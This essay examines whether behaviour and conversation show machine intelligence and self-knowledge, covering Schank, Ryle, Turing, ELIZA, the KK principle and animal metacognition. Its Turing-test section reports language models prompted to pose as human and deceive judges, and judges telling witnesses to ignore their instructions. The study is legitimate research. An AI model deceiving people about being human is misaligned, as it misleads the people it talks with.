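# Judging machine intelligence and understanding by behaviour: communication, self-knowledge and the limits of looking inside

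## What does judging a machine by asking and observing mean?

People judge one another's minds mostly by speech and behaviour. A teacher questions a pupil, and an employer watches a new hire work. A behavioural criterion extends this practice to machines. It is a standard for deciding whether a system has a mental capacity, such as knowing or understanding something, from what the system says and does. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether such a standard is good enough for machines and whether anything better is available.

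*Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Schank and Owens, 1987) states the position briefly and rather frankly. Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, had spent years on programs that read simple stories and answered questions about them. The philosopher John Searle had already criticised these programs as answering without understanding. In the paper, Schank and his colleague Christopher Owens try to say what the field is after. They start with chess, which many people had once thought no machine could play without real intelligence. By 1987 anyone could buy a good chess machine for a few hundred dollars, and the best machines played at a world-class level, but nobody called them intelligent in any general sense. Schank and Owens ask whether a machine that translated well would leave us just as dissatisfied.

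Schank and Owens concluded that researchers had never been clear about what they expected, not that chess had been a bad choice of task. The chess machines did not remember their games or study their losses to avoid repeating them. In *Where's the AI*, Schank later said more bluntly that such programs stopped counting as AI because they worked and people got used to them. Copying people in every detail could not be the goal either, since only a psychologist would want a machine that adds by counting on its fingers. So Schank and Owens asked what intelligence is in any person, animal or machine, and answered with five features.

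- Communication. People can exchange nothing with a rock or a tree, a little with a dog or a cat, and a great deal with one another.
- Internal knowledge. An intelligent entity should know what it knows, and know something about what it is thinking.
- World knowledge. It should be aware of the world outside, find information about it when needed, and make sense of new experience in terms of old.
- Intentionality, by which they mean the pursuit of goals. (Philosophers usually mean something else by the word: the way a thought or a sentence is about a thing.) What counts is how flexibly the entity fits its plans to new situations. Counting the plans would be no use, because a computer can store as many as one likes.
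- Creativity. This runs from finding a new route to food when the old one is blocked up to Newtonian mechanics.

None of the five defines intelligence by itself, and Schank and Owens allow that a being could lack any one of them and still count as intelligent. In their abstract, they take the stricter position that every human, animal or intelligent machine must show these aspects to some degree. The two statements are not quite consistent. They probably meant the looser one, since they admit exceptions in their discussion, such as clever people whom nobody can talk to.

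Communication is a kind of behaviour, so anyone can check for it by trying to communicate. Internal knowledge is harder to check. Their example is a person who will not start on a solution if finishing it takes a fact that he knows he lacks and knows he cannot reasonably get. They wrote that probably only humans reason about their own knowledge like this. We have no way of telling whether dogs do, and programmers could make computers do it in rudimentary ways, but the results would not be very convincing. Unfortunately, they wrote, "only the subjective criteria of asking questions and observing behavior" seem to be useful for finding out whether a machine has this feature.

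"Subjective" is an odd word for answers and actions that anyone can witness. Presumably they meant that the questioner has to use judgement because no instrument can settle the matter. It is odder that the sentence covers computer programs, which a programmer can open and inspect. A few pages later they print samples of the notation in which Schank's programs stored facts. "John took a bus to New York" is entered under PTRANS, a code for physical transfer from place to place, with slots for the actor, the destination and the means. Anyone who has learned the notation can see that the program holds this fact, but the entry doesn't show whether the program knows that it holds it.

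Schank listed the same five features in a companion article, "What Is AI, Anyway?" (*AI Magazine*, Vol. 8 No. 4, 1987), which a source book on the foundations of AI reprinted in 1990. Coyne (1995), in *Designing Information Technology in the Postmodern Age*, quotes the article's wording on internal knowledge, which goes a little further than the report's. Schank writes that intelligent entities should know when they need something and what they think about something, and that they "should know that they know it".

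### Schank's verdict on his own program

Schank continued to use internal knowledge as a test and applied it to his own work. In 2014 the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific idea was ready for retirement, and Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, nominated his own field. He was then working on a program that would hold an intelligent conversation about medical issues. He said the program was not intelligent because it lacked any knowledge of itself. It did not understand its own sentences, he said, and "it doesn't know what it knows". In an interview, IEET's *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI*, he said that Google Search may be very useful but "does not know what it found".

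This verdict is hard to reconcile with the 1987 report in two ways. In the report, the lack of a single feature was not supposed to disqualify anything, but here the lack of self-knowledge is the main reason for disqualification. Schank also mentions no question that the medical program had failed. He was building it and presumably knew that it contained nothing that kept track of its own knowledge. That is evidence about how a program works, the kind of evidence that the 1987 sentence leaves out.

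Schank did judge by asking when he served as a judge for the Loebner Prize, as he describes in the same essay. In this contest, modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It took him perhaps thirty seconds to tell. The contestants were chatbots of the early 2010s, so the result is weak evidence about present systems. Schank questioned machines built by strangers but relied on his knowledge of a machine's workings when he had it.

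### Three claims about behaviour

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together three claims, which are easier to keep apart if each has a name.

- The identity claim: intelligence consists in behaviour. To be intelligent is to act in certain ways, or to be disposed to, and there is nothing further to find.
- The evidence claim: behaviour is evidence of intelligence.
- The only-evidence claim: behaviour is the only evidence of intelligence that anyone can get.

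Hardly anyone disputes the evidence claim. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars was willing to call a person a behaviourist, in a loose sense, for insisting that behaviour must confirm any hypothesis about the mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats this attitude as close to inescapable in science and ordinary life. But the entry describes the attitude as the view that nobody can know of a difference between two states of mind unless some difference in behaviour goes with it, which is already the only-evidence claim, or very near it. The entry also calls the step to the identity claim, from "behaviour warrants the attribution of belief" to "believing consists in behaviour", short and in some ways appealing, because people learn to use words like "believe" and "desire" in close connection with how people who have beliefs and desires tend to act.

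A person can still accept the evidence claim and reject the other two. Suppose a program answers some questions about chemistry and replies "I don't know" to the rest. A chemist questions it for an afternoon and finds its refusals appropriate. She concludes that it looks up answers in a store of facts and detects when one is missing, so in a modest way it keeps track of what it knows. The next morning she reads the source code and withdraws her conclusion, because the code contains no such check. The programmer had guessed what visitors would ask and typed in every reply by hand, including the refusals.

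The afternoon's replies gave the chemist reasonable evidence. She also counts the code as evidence, so she does not hold the only-evidence claim. Someone may object that the replies were faultless. She will answer that keeping track of one's knowledge happens between the question and the reply, and that it did not happen in this program. She thereby rejects the identity claim. A defender of that claim could respond that one question the programmer had failed to guess would have exposed the program, so the difference did lie in behaviour, namely in what the program would have done. The chemist can agree that the extra question would reveal the difference and still deny that the difference consists in how the program would have answered.

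In their sentence about asking and observing, Schank and Owens make the only-evidence claim about just one feature, and they soften it with "seem". They seem unsympathetic to the identity claim, since machines that played superb chess did not satisfy them. But they complained that the machines did not remember or learn, and those are also failures of behaviour. A behaviourist could share these complaints and ask for a wider range of performance. Schank's position was clearer by 2014, when he expected the conversation to be intelligent but denied that the program was intelligent.

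### Behaviourism

The fullest defence of the identity claim is analytical behaviourism, the theory that to ascribe a mental state to someone is to describe what he does or would do in various situations. Psychologists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner, who wanted to do psychology without appeal to inner causes, were behaviourists in a different sense. The theory's classic text is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which attacks what Ryle calls the official doctrine, inherited from Descartes. According to this doctrine, each person has a public body and a private mind, knows his own mind directly, and can only make shaky inferences about other people's from how their bodies behave.

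Ryle thought the doctrine a category mistake. A visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is makes this kind of mistake. He takes the university for another item like those he has seen, when it is the way they are organised. Someone who watches a boxer feint and parry and then looks for the cleverness behind the feinting makes the same mistake, because the cleverness is in how the boxer fights. Calling him clever is like calling a glass brittle. The word describes how he would perform under many conditions, not a hidden event that caused his movements.

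His argument against hidden causes compares minds to railway signal-boxes. A passenger who sees a signal move can infer that somebody pulled a lever, because people have been inside signal-boxes and seen how levers and signals connect. The official doctrine holds that nobody can ever visit another mind. If that were true, nobody could have established how minds and movements connect, and no spectator could have had any idea what a chess player was doing. But anyone who plays chess can follow a game, so the doctrine must be wrong.

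Ryle therefore asserts something close to the identity claim, and he rejects the idea that behaviour is a poor substitute for looking at the mind itself. That idea makes the only-evidence claim sound like bad news, and it lies behind the word "unfortunately" in Schank and Owens. Coyne similarly complains that Schank's list takes for granted a division between an inner world of self-knowledge and an outer world of objects. Machines do alter Ryle's argument in one respect, because a computer program has inner workings that control its behaviour and that people can inspect.

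How far Ryle was a behaviourist is open to interpretation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his views led others to describe him as a "logical behaviourist". He wrote that when we credit people with qualities of mind "we are referring to those overt acts and utterances themselves". The Philosophers' Magazine quotes this line but cautions against reading it as simply equating minds with outward acts. Ryle also thought people could do silent things intelligently, such as solving an anagram in their heads.

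Analytical behaviourism has two well-known difficulties, the first of which is circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who believes that he has a dental appointment at two. His turning up at two shows the belief only if he also wants to be there on time, and wanting is another mental state, so the translation into pure behaviour is never complete. The second difficulty concerns causes, and Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers it the most telling. Suppose Brad keeps acting jealously, and we think he does so because he is jealous and not because he is rehearsing for a play. If his jealousy just is his tendency to act this way, it cannot cause him to act this way, since nothing causes itself. Ryle would say that jealousy explains Brad's conduct as brittleness explains why a glass broke, but this seems inadequate when we want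 to know whether jealousy or rehearsal is producing the behaviour.

The philosopher Edward Feser raises a different objection to the identity claim, in reply to writers who argue that AI already has genuine intelligence. Feser (2026) points out that if someone defines gold so broadly that imitation gold fits the definition, he cannot use it to prove that a lump is real gold, even if it is. In the same way, a definition of intelligence that a mere simulation would meet begs the question. The objection works against anyone who agrees that something can simulate intelligence without having it. Everybody accepts the equivalent distinction for gold because chemists have a separate test. A convinced behaviourist denies that such a test exists for intelligence, so the analogy will not persuade him until someone supplies one.

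### Functionalism

Functionalism developed largely as an alternative to behaviourism, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the first version in the 1960s. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. The belief about the dentist is whatever state results from the receptionist's phone call, combines with a wish to be on time, and sends the man out of the door at half past one. The belief can now be a cause of his behaviour. The definition still refers to other mental states, but this circularity is no longer a problem if one defines the whole set together.

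On most versions of functionalism, a mind can run on neurons or silicon, just as a valve can be plastic or metal so long as it controls the flow. This supports the possibility of machine minds more than it supports the identity claim. A functionalist would side with the chemist, because her program gave the right replies but had no state whose job was to register a gap in its knowledge. Behaviour is still evidence of how a system is organised inside, and so is an inspection of the inside, where someone can carry one out and make sense of it.

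### What a language model is

The dispute is now mainly about language models, which work quite differently from Schank's programs. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to converse and carry out tasks. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for each possible next token. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

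The network computes with two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. The weights are the strengths of the connections in the network, and training sets them. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the token that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. After training, the weights normally stay the same whatever a user types. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer, so the activations change with every input.

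Schank and Owens already distinguished ordinary computers, which manipulate symbols and data structures, from "neural-like systems", which "manipulate connection strengths and activation levels". An engineer with access to a language model can record all these numbers, which nobody can do for their counterparts in a living human brain. But the record contains no PTRANS entry with John in the actor's slot. No programmer wrote the facts in, and the numbers have no labels.

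## Does ease of communication show intelligence?

Of the five features that Schank and Owens listed, communication is the one that language models most obviously have. Their case for treating it as a sign of intelligence takes up a single paragraph and runs roughly like this:

1. People communicate far better with one another than with a dog, and not at all with a rock.
2. Two parties can discuss a topic only as far as both of them know it. A small child may know some physics, but an adult who wants to talk physics with her must put it in terms she understands.
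3. So the easier it is to communicate with something, the more it probably knows, and the more intelligent it seems.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, which treats knowledge as a ceiling on how well someone can communicate. Good communication is therefore much stronger evidence of knowledge than bad communication is of ignorance. If a conversation about magnets goes well, the child must know something about magnets, but if it goes badly, she may know nothing about them, or she may be shy or tired, or speak only Portuguese.

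Schank and Owens admitted exceptions. People should not treat a traveller as a moron because he does not speak the language of the country, and some clever people are impossible to talk to. An interpreter would solve the traveller's problem, and we could say that ease of communication counts only between parties who share a language. The clever person is harder to allow for, because he shares the language and knows the topic but lacks patience, or any sense of what his listener needs. We would have to know that he could explain himself if he tried, and by then we would already know a good deal about his mind.

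Both exceptions are intelligent people who communicate badly. Schank and Owens give no example of something stupid that communicates well. A vending machine is one possible example, since it takes an order faster than most waiters. But it accepts only a few orders, and Schank and Owens could fairly reply that communication has to cover many topics.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already proposed a much stricter version of the criterion. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. An interrogator in one room puts questions to a man and a woman in another and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In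 the version that later became standard, a machine and a person both claim to be human, and the judge has to pick the person.

The players type their answers, partly so that their voices do not give them away. Turing also wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he thought it as unfair to mark a machine down for its looks as to mark a man down for being slower than an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player thinks for thirty seconds and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Perhaps Turing intended this, since we expect people to be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

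Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he made a modest claim for his test. If a machine passed, people would have no better grounds for denying intelligence to it than to the human player. He did not claim that a pass would prove some further fact behind the answers. He also thought a failure would show little. A man pretending to be a computer would do badly, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. Turing called this a very strong objection, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

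Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that later writers often treated a figure of about this size as the pass mark, though Turing never set one.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, is the example missing from Schank and Owens's paragraph. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at MIT between 1964 and 1966. In the paper *ELIZA*, he explains that the program looks for key words in what the user types. A key word triggers a rule that breaks the sentence into parts, and a second rule builds a reply out of them. When the program finds no key word, it needs another way to reply, such as a stock request to go on. If someone types "I am unhappy with my brother", a rule for "I am" could take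 the rest of the sentence, change "my" to "your" and insert the result into a ready-made frame to produce "How long have you been unhappy with your brother?" The program can give this reply even though nothing in it represents brothers or unhappiness.

In its best-known script, DOCTOR, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. This role suited the program because a therapist can answer a statement with a question and need not know anything about the patient's life. The user supplied the topic and the facts, and also worked out why each reply made sense. According to an account repeated on a page at Seton Hill University, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations with the program. The story is second-hand, and it doesn't quite show that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people also want to keep their diaries private.

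Weizenbaum (1966) hoped his explanation of the program would prompt a less favourable reassessment, and wrote that few programs "ever needed it more". In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. This is reasonable, but it creates a problem for using ease of communication as a measure of intelligence. If the user only wants to talk about her brother, the conversation goes easily even though she does nearly all of the communicating.

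### Language models in the imitation game

Judges in earlier three-player tests correctly identified language models more than nine times in ten. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released very different results, which they published the next year with a longer test added. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. A typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

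All the language models received a prompt (written instructions) that told them to convince the judge they were human and gave some background, such as recent news. Some were also told to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the human. A judge who guessed at random would make this mistake half the time.

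| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups | 15-minute test (Prolific) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

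ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention, and mostly they were. But they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real person nearly three times in four. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes, replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Judges still could not pick out the person. Prolific participants chose LLaMa as the human nine percentage points less often than in the five-minute games, so the extra time may have helped a little, though the difference could easily be chance.

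Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the language, such as a typo. Some decided that a witness must be human because it did not know something any AI should know, and these verdicts were among the more accurate. Verdicts also tended to be accurate when judges typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few judges did either.

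These scores do not seem to measure intelligence. The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73%, although the network, and presumably its knowledge, stayed the same. GPT-4o, which can write working programs, did no better than ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human being, or fails to fit the judge's idea of a machine.

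They also argue that a model cannot win by simple tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it plays against. This seems partly right. ELIZA cannot follow an instruction, so telling it to adopt a persona would not have helped, and a pass therefore does take a real command of conversation. It may not take much more than that if the judge only makes small talk, such as asking about weekend plans. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that models have passed only a very simple version of the test, in which people do not perform well, but Turing's own forecast was for five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator.

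Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail their test in Finnish, a language with relatively little training text and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They had the model write its own role instructions. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Although the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, judges asked only about five questions on average while also answering someone else's. Thirty-six verdicts are also too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the model from a human.

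The Finnish judges' mistakes are more informative than the score. In 23 assessments, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided six times. Segersven and Henttonen note that in similar games between groups of people, language had been the most reliable clue. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

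Models do not pass in every setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans. This is a weaker result than Jones and Bergen's, but the set-ups were so different that the two are hard to compare.

### Thought without conversation

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., with global aphasia, which severely impairs both speech and comprehension. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. The study concludes that people can understand events presented without words even when the brain's language network is not working, although healthy people normally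 use it for this. People with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly and with little grammar, can also reason about other people's thoughts. In *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, they looked at pictures of people and said, in very short sentences, what the people might be thinking.

Other evidence, however, links language impairment to poorer reasoning. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews studies by Baldo and coworkers, who gave stroke patients card-sorting tasks and visual puzzles. Patients with worse comprehension and naming did worse, and those with aphasia had particular trouble with puzzles that involved relating several features. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* suggests that researchers disagree because they study different patients. Patients who have lost mainly grammar reason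 fairly well, perhaps because they can still talk to themselves silently, while those who have lost the core of language, and cannot even match a word to a picture, reason badly.

S.A. and P.R. scored well at matching words to pictures, so on this view they are not the decisive cases they appear to be. But the poor reasoners are not decisive either, because a stroke that destroys the core of language may also damage nearby areas that reasoning needs. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* similarly suggests that damage to areas for cognitive control might explain why some people with severe word-finding trouble struggled to sort objects by a single feature, such as colour, while others did not.

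The dispute hardly matters for judging intelligence by conversation, because both sides accept that some people who can barely hold a conversation reason well. It matters more for whether intelligence could develop without language at all. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought developed separately, and adults with aphasia had usually been talking for decades before their strokes. Animals are better evidence on this question. New Caledonian crows, which have no language, make hooked tools out of twigs and use them to pull insects from holes.

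### Fluency without reasoning

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently and grammatically, with normal intonation, but what they say is often empty, and many of them do not notice. They show that fluency is not the same as communication. *From thought to language* places the fault in the link between words and concepts, not in thinking itself, so these speakers are not examples of language without thought. A clearer example of language holding up better than another ability comes from *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*, in which one participant had fairly mild aphasia but severe difficulty with every numerical task.

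The language models of a few years ago had a similar profile. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. They judged models surprisingly good at the first and patchy at the second. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so this no longer describes the best ones. But a user in 2023 could not tell from a model's grammar whether to trust its arithmetic, even though good prose had usually been some guide to a human writer's general competence.

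### Which inference is stronger?

The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought. *AI and its consequences for the written word* suggests that people impressed by ChatGPT have turned this into something like "what is clearly said is clearly thought". Neither claim implies the other, and both fail as rules, since the stranded traveller is a counterexample to Tegnér's version and ELIZA to the reversed one. But they are not equally weak as evidence.

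Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it turns up more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we can converse easily with half of all intelligent things and one in a hundred unintelligent things. An easy conversation then multiplies the odds that something is intelligent by 50, which is 0.5 divided by 0.01. A failed conversation only roughly halves the odds, because it happens with 50% of intelligent things and 99% of unintelligent ones. So success in communication is much better evidence of intelligence than failure is of its absence. We are sure that rocks aren't intelligent because they do nothing else that suggests a mind either. S.A. and P.R., by contrast, could show without words what they understood.

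Chatbots raise the share of unintelligent things we can converse with easily. If that share is one in four, and we can converse easily with half of intelligent things, an easy conversation only doubles the odds that something is intelligent, and a failed one divides them by 1.5. An easy conversation is still stronger evidence for intelligence than a failed one is against it, but only slightly.

Unintelligent systems get through small talk fairly often, because the judge supplies so much of it. They should get through less often if the judge asks about things he has not mentioned himself and follows up the answers. For example, an adult can ask a child why a magnet picks up a paper clip but not a penny, and then ask what the magnet would do to a spoon she has not tried. Her answers are good evidence of what she knows about magnets, but rather weaker evidence of her general intelligence.

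## What is it to know what one knows?

The intelligent person in Schank and Owens's example doesn't start on a problem when he knows he can't get a fact he needs to solve it. Suppose a man wants to send a parcel to an old school friend. He could find a box, wrap the present and buy the stamps, but he won't bother if he knows that he lacks her address and that nobody he can reach has it.

His knowledge of boxes and stamps is first-order knowledge, which is knowledge about the world. His knowledge that he lacks the address is second-order, because it is about what he does or does not know. He needs both kinds in order to stop, since he must also know that nobody he can reach has the address, which is a fact about the world. If he knows that his sister has it, he will ask her. If he wrongly thinks he remembers it, he will post the parcel to the wrong house, and if he remembers it but doesn't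 trust his memory, he will ring his sister unnecessarily.

Psychologists call this ability metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, divide it into monitoring, which means judging how one's own thinking is going, and control, which means using that judgement to plan, change strategy or ask for help. Monitoring doesn't always lead to control. The man might know that he lacks the address and wrap the parcel anyway. An observer sees only what he does and has to infer his judgement from it.

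### The KK principle

Philosophers have asked whether knowing something always means also knowing that one knows it. The KK principle, Kp → KKp, is that it does. Here Kp means "one knows that p". Jaakko Hintikka, one of the founders of the logic of knowledge, defended the principle in 1962. Its negative counterpart, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, is that whoever does not know something knows that they don't.

The man with the parcel satisfies the negative principle, at least about the address, but almost all philosophers of knowledge reject the principle as a general rule. A woman who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know that Canberra is, and she is unaware that she doesn't know it. She has also never thought about countless other facts.

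The KK principle is harder to dismiss. Hintikka's argument for it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs it, assumes that knowledge requires conclusive evidence, which is evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing. Suppose my evidence for p leaves open that I do not know p. Further inquiry could then reveal that I don't, which would be a reason to stop believing p. So my evidence was not conclusive.

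Hintikka did not claim that the everyday concept works like this. People say a dog knows where its bowl is, although a dog presumably has no concept of knowledge and so cannot know that it knows. He could reply that they are using the word in a weaker sense. He also thought the strong concept was a bad one for science, since evidence that rules out any further doubt would end discussion.

Some theories of the everyday concept of knowledge make the principle look unlikely. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. A birdwatcher might identify warblers by their song and nearly always be right, though nobody has ever checked. A reliabilist would say that when she hears a chiffchaff in the hedge, she knows it is there. But she has no way of telling how reliable her identifications are, so she may not know that she knows.

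A puzzle about a surprise exam also counts against unlimited self-knowledge. A teacher announces a surprise exam for some day next term. Her pupils reason that it cannot be on the last day, because by the evening before they would expect it. They then rule out the day before that in the same way, and so on back to the start of term. Yet she can obviously surprise them. Some philosophers think the pupils wrongly assume that they can keep adding levels of knowledge, since ruling out each earlier day requires them to know that they know that the later steps work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that asking someone "Do you know that?" usually invites her to check her answer against a higher standard, so at some point the pupils should stop saying yes.

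### Williamson's argument

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave the most influential argument against KK in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). In it, Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can see roughly how tall it is but cannot judge its height to the inch, and he knows this. *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* (Sharon and Spectre, 2008) sets out the argument roughly as follows.

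1. Magoo knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
2. By KK, he knows that he knows this.
3. He knows that he cannot tell heights an inch apart. If the tree were 4 inches tall, he could not have ruled out 3. So he knows that if he knows it is not 3 inches tall, it is not 4 inches tall either.
4. He puts the last two steps together and comes to know that the tree is not 4 inches tall.
5. He repeats the reasoning for 5 inches, for 6, and so on. After 663 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall.

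But the tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. So one of the assumptions must be false, and Williamson thinks KK is the least plausible of them.

The problem is easier to see with a larger margin. Suppose the tree is 666 inches tall, and Magoo can rule out heights more than 50 inches from the true one but no closer ones. He knows that the tree is not 600 inches tall, because 600 is 66 inches off. But for all he can see, the tree might be 620 inches tall, and if it were, he could not rule out 600. So he does not know that he knows the tree is not 600 inches tall.

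With a 50-inch margin for error, each further level of knowledge needs another 50 inches. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, finds this hard to accept because it limits how many levels anyone can reach, even about the most obvious things. Magoo would have only thirteen levels of knowledge that the tree is not a thousandth of an inch tall.

Sharon and Spectre reply that step 3 is true only of what Magoo knows just by looking. If he had measured a 101-inch tree with a tape, he would know that it was not 100 inches tall, although the difference is only an inch. In the argument, he knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall, but he knows by inference that it is not 4. Step 3 does not cover knowledge gained by inference, so the reasoning stops after one round. Williamson could widen step 3 to include whatever Magoo infers from what he sees. This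 is not absurd, because thinking about what he saw should not let him judge the height much more precisely. But Sharon and Spectre only need the widened premise to be no more certain than KK, and it doesn't seem any more certain.

Dutant considers another reply, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which ties the margin to Magoo's estimate rather than the true height. If Magoo estimates 650 inches, he cannot rule out heights near 650, because he might have made the same estimate of a slightly taller or shorter tree. But if he knows what his estimate is, he can work out which heights it excludes, and KK holds. Halpern's model assumes that Magoo never mistakes his own estimate. When Dutant drops this assumption, KK can fail again. Whether Magoo knows that he knows then depends on how accurately he registers his own state, which seems right to me.

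Williamson still rejects KK. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, he considers someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock with one hand, and shows that KK fails across a wide range of models of this case, including ones much more complicated than his original. The argument also works against the weaker principle that whoever knows something is at least in a position to know that they know it. Being perfect at logic would not help. Some philosophers now look for a compromise. Fiat (2025), in *Knowing to infinity*, argues that even with a margin for error, people can know some things at every level and other things only at the lower levels.

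We can judge minds without settling who is right about KK. Even a defender of KK can admit that people often think they know things they don't, so a test that required complete self-knowledge would fail every human being. Schank and Owens ask only that intelligent entities "have some knowledge about themselves", which makes the question one of how much self-knowledge something has.

### The feeling of knowing

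People clearly have some knowledge of what they know. Most of us have failed to remember a name while being sure that we would recognise it. In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart tested this feeling by asking people general-knowledge questions. When they could not answer one, he asked whether they felt that they knew the answer anyway, and later he had them choose from several possible answers. They chose correctly more often when they had felt that they knew the answer. So they could tell, to some extent, what was in their memories even when they could not recall it.

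People may feel that they know something without having searched their memories and found it there. In 1997 the psychologist Asher Koriat studied a related judgement, how well people think they have memorised something. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites his work for the point that such judgements can rest on shallow cues such as familiarity rather than on access to the memory itself. A student who has read a chapter four times finds every page familiar and decides that she knows it. She is often right, because people tend to remember what they have read four times. But she may recognise a proof from the chapter and still be unable to reproduce it in an exam.

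Her judgement is still about her own knowledge and still useful, but it isn't evidence that she inspected that knowledge. A teacher who had watched her read the chapter four times could have made the same guess. People who judge by such cues will also make predictable mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that weak students often overestimate their abilities and prepare too little, although training can improve their self-assessment.

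### Can monkeys decline a test?

Schank and Owens guessed that only humans reason about their own knowledge, but saw no way to test this in dogs. A dog can't tell us that it has forgotten something, but an experimenter can give an animal a memory test that it can decline, then see whether it declines when it has forgotten.

The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues did much of the early work. *Monkeys Show They Know What They Know* (Wright, 2004) describes one study in which they trained two nine-year-old rhesus monkeys on a video game. The monkeys watched a series of pictures, then saw one more and had to decide whether it had been in the series. If they were unsure, they could decline to answer.

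Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a different task, in which a monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from others. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* explains, the monkeys could sometimes skip the test and take a food they liked less. After long delays they remembered less and declined more tests. More importantly, according to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, they were right more often on the tests they had chosen to take than on the ones they could not decline.

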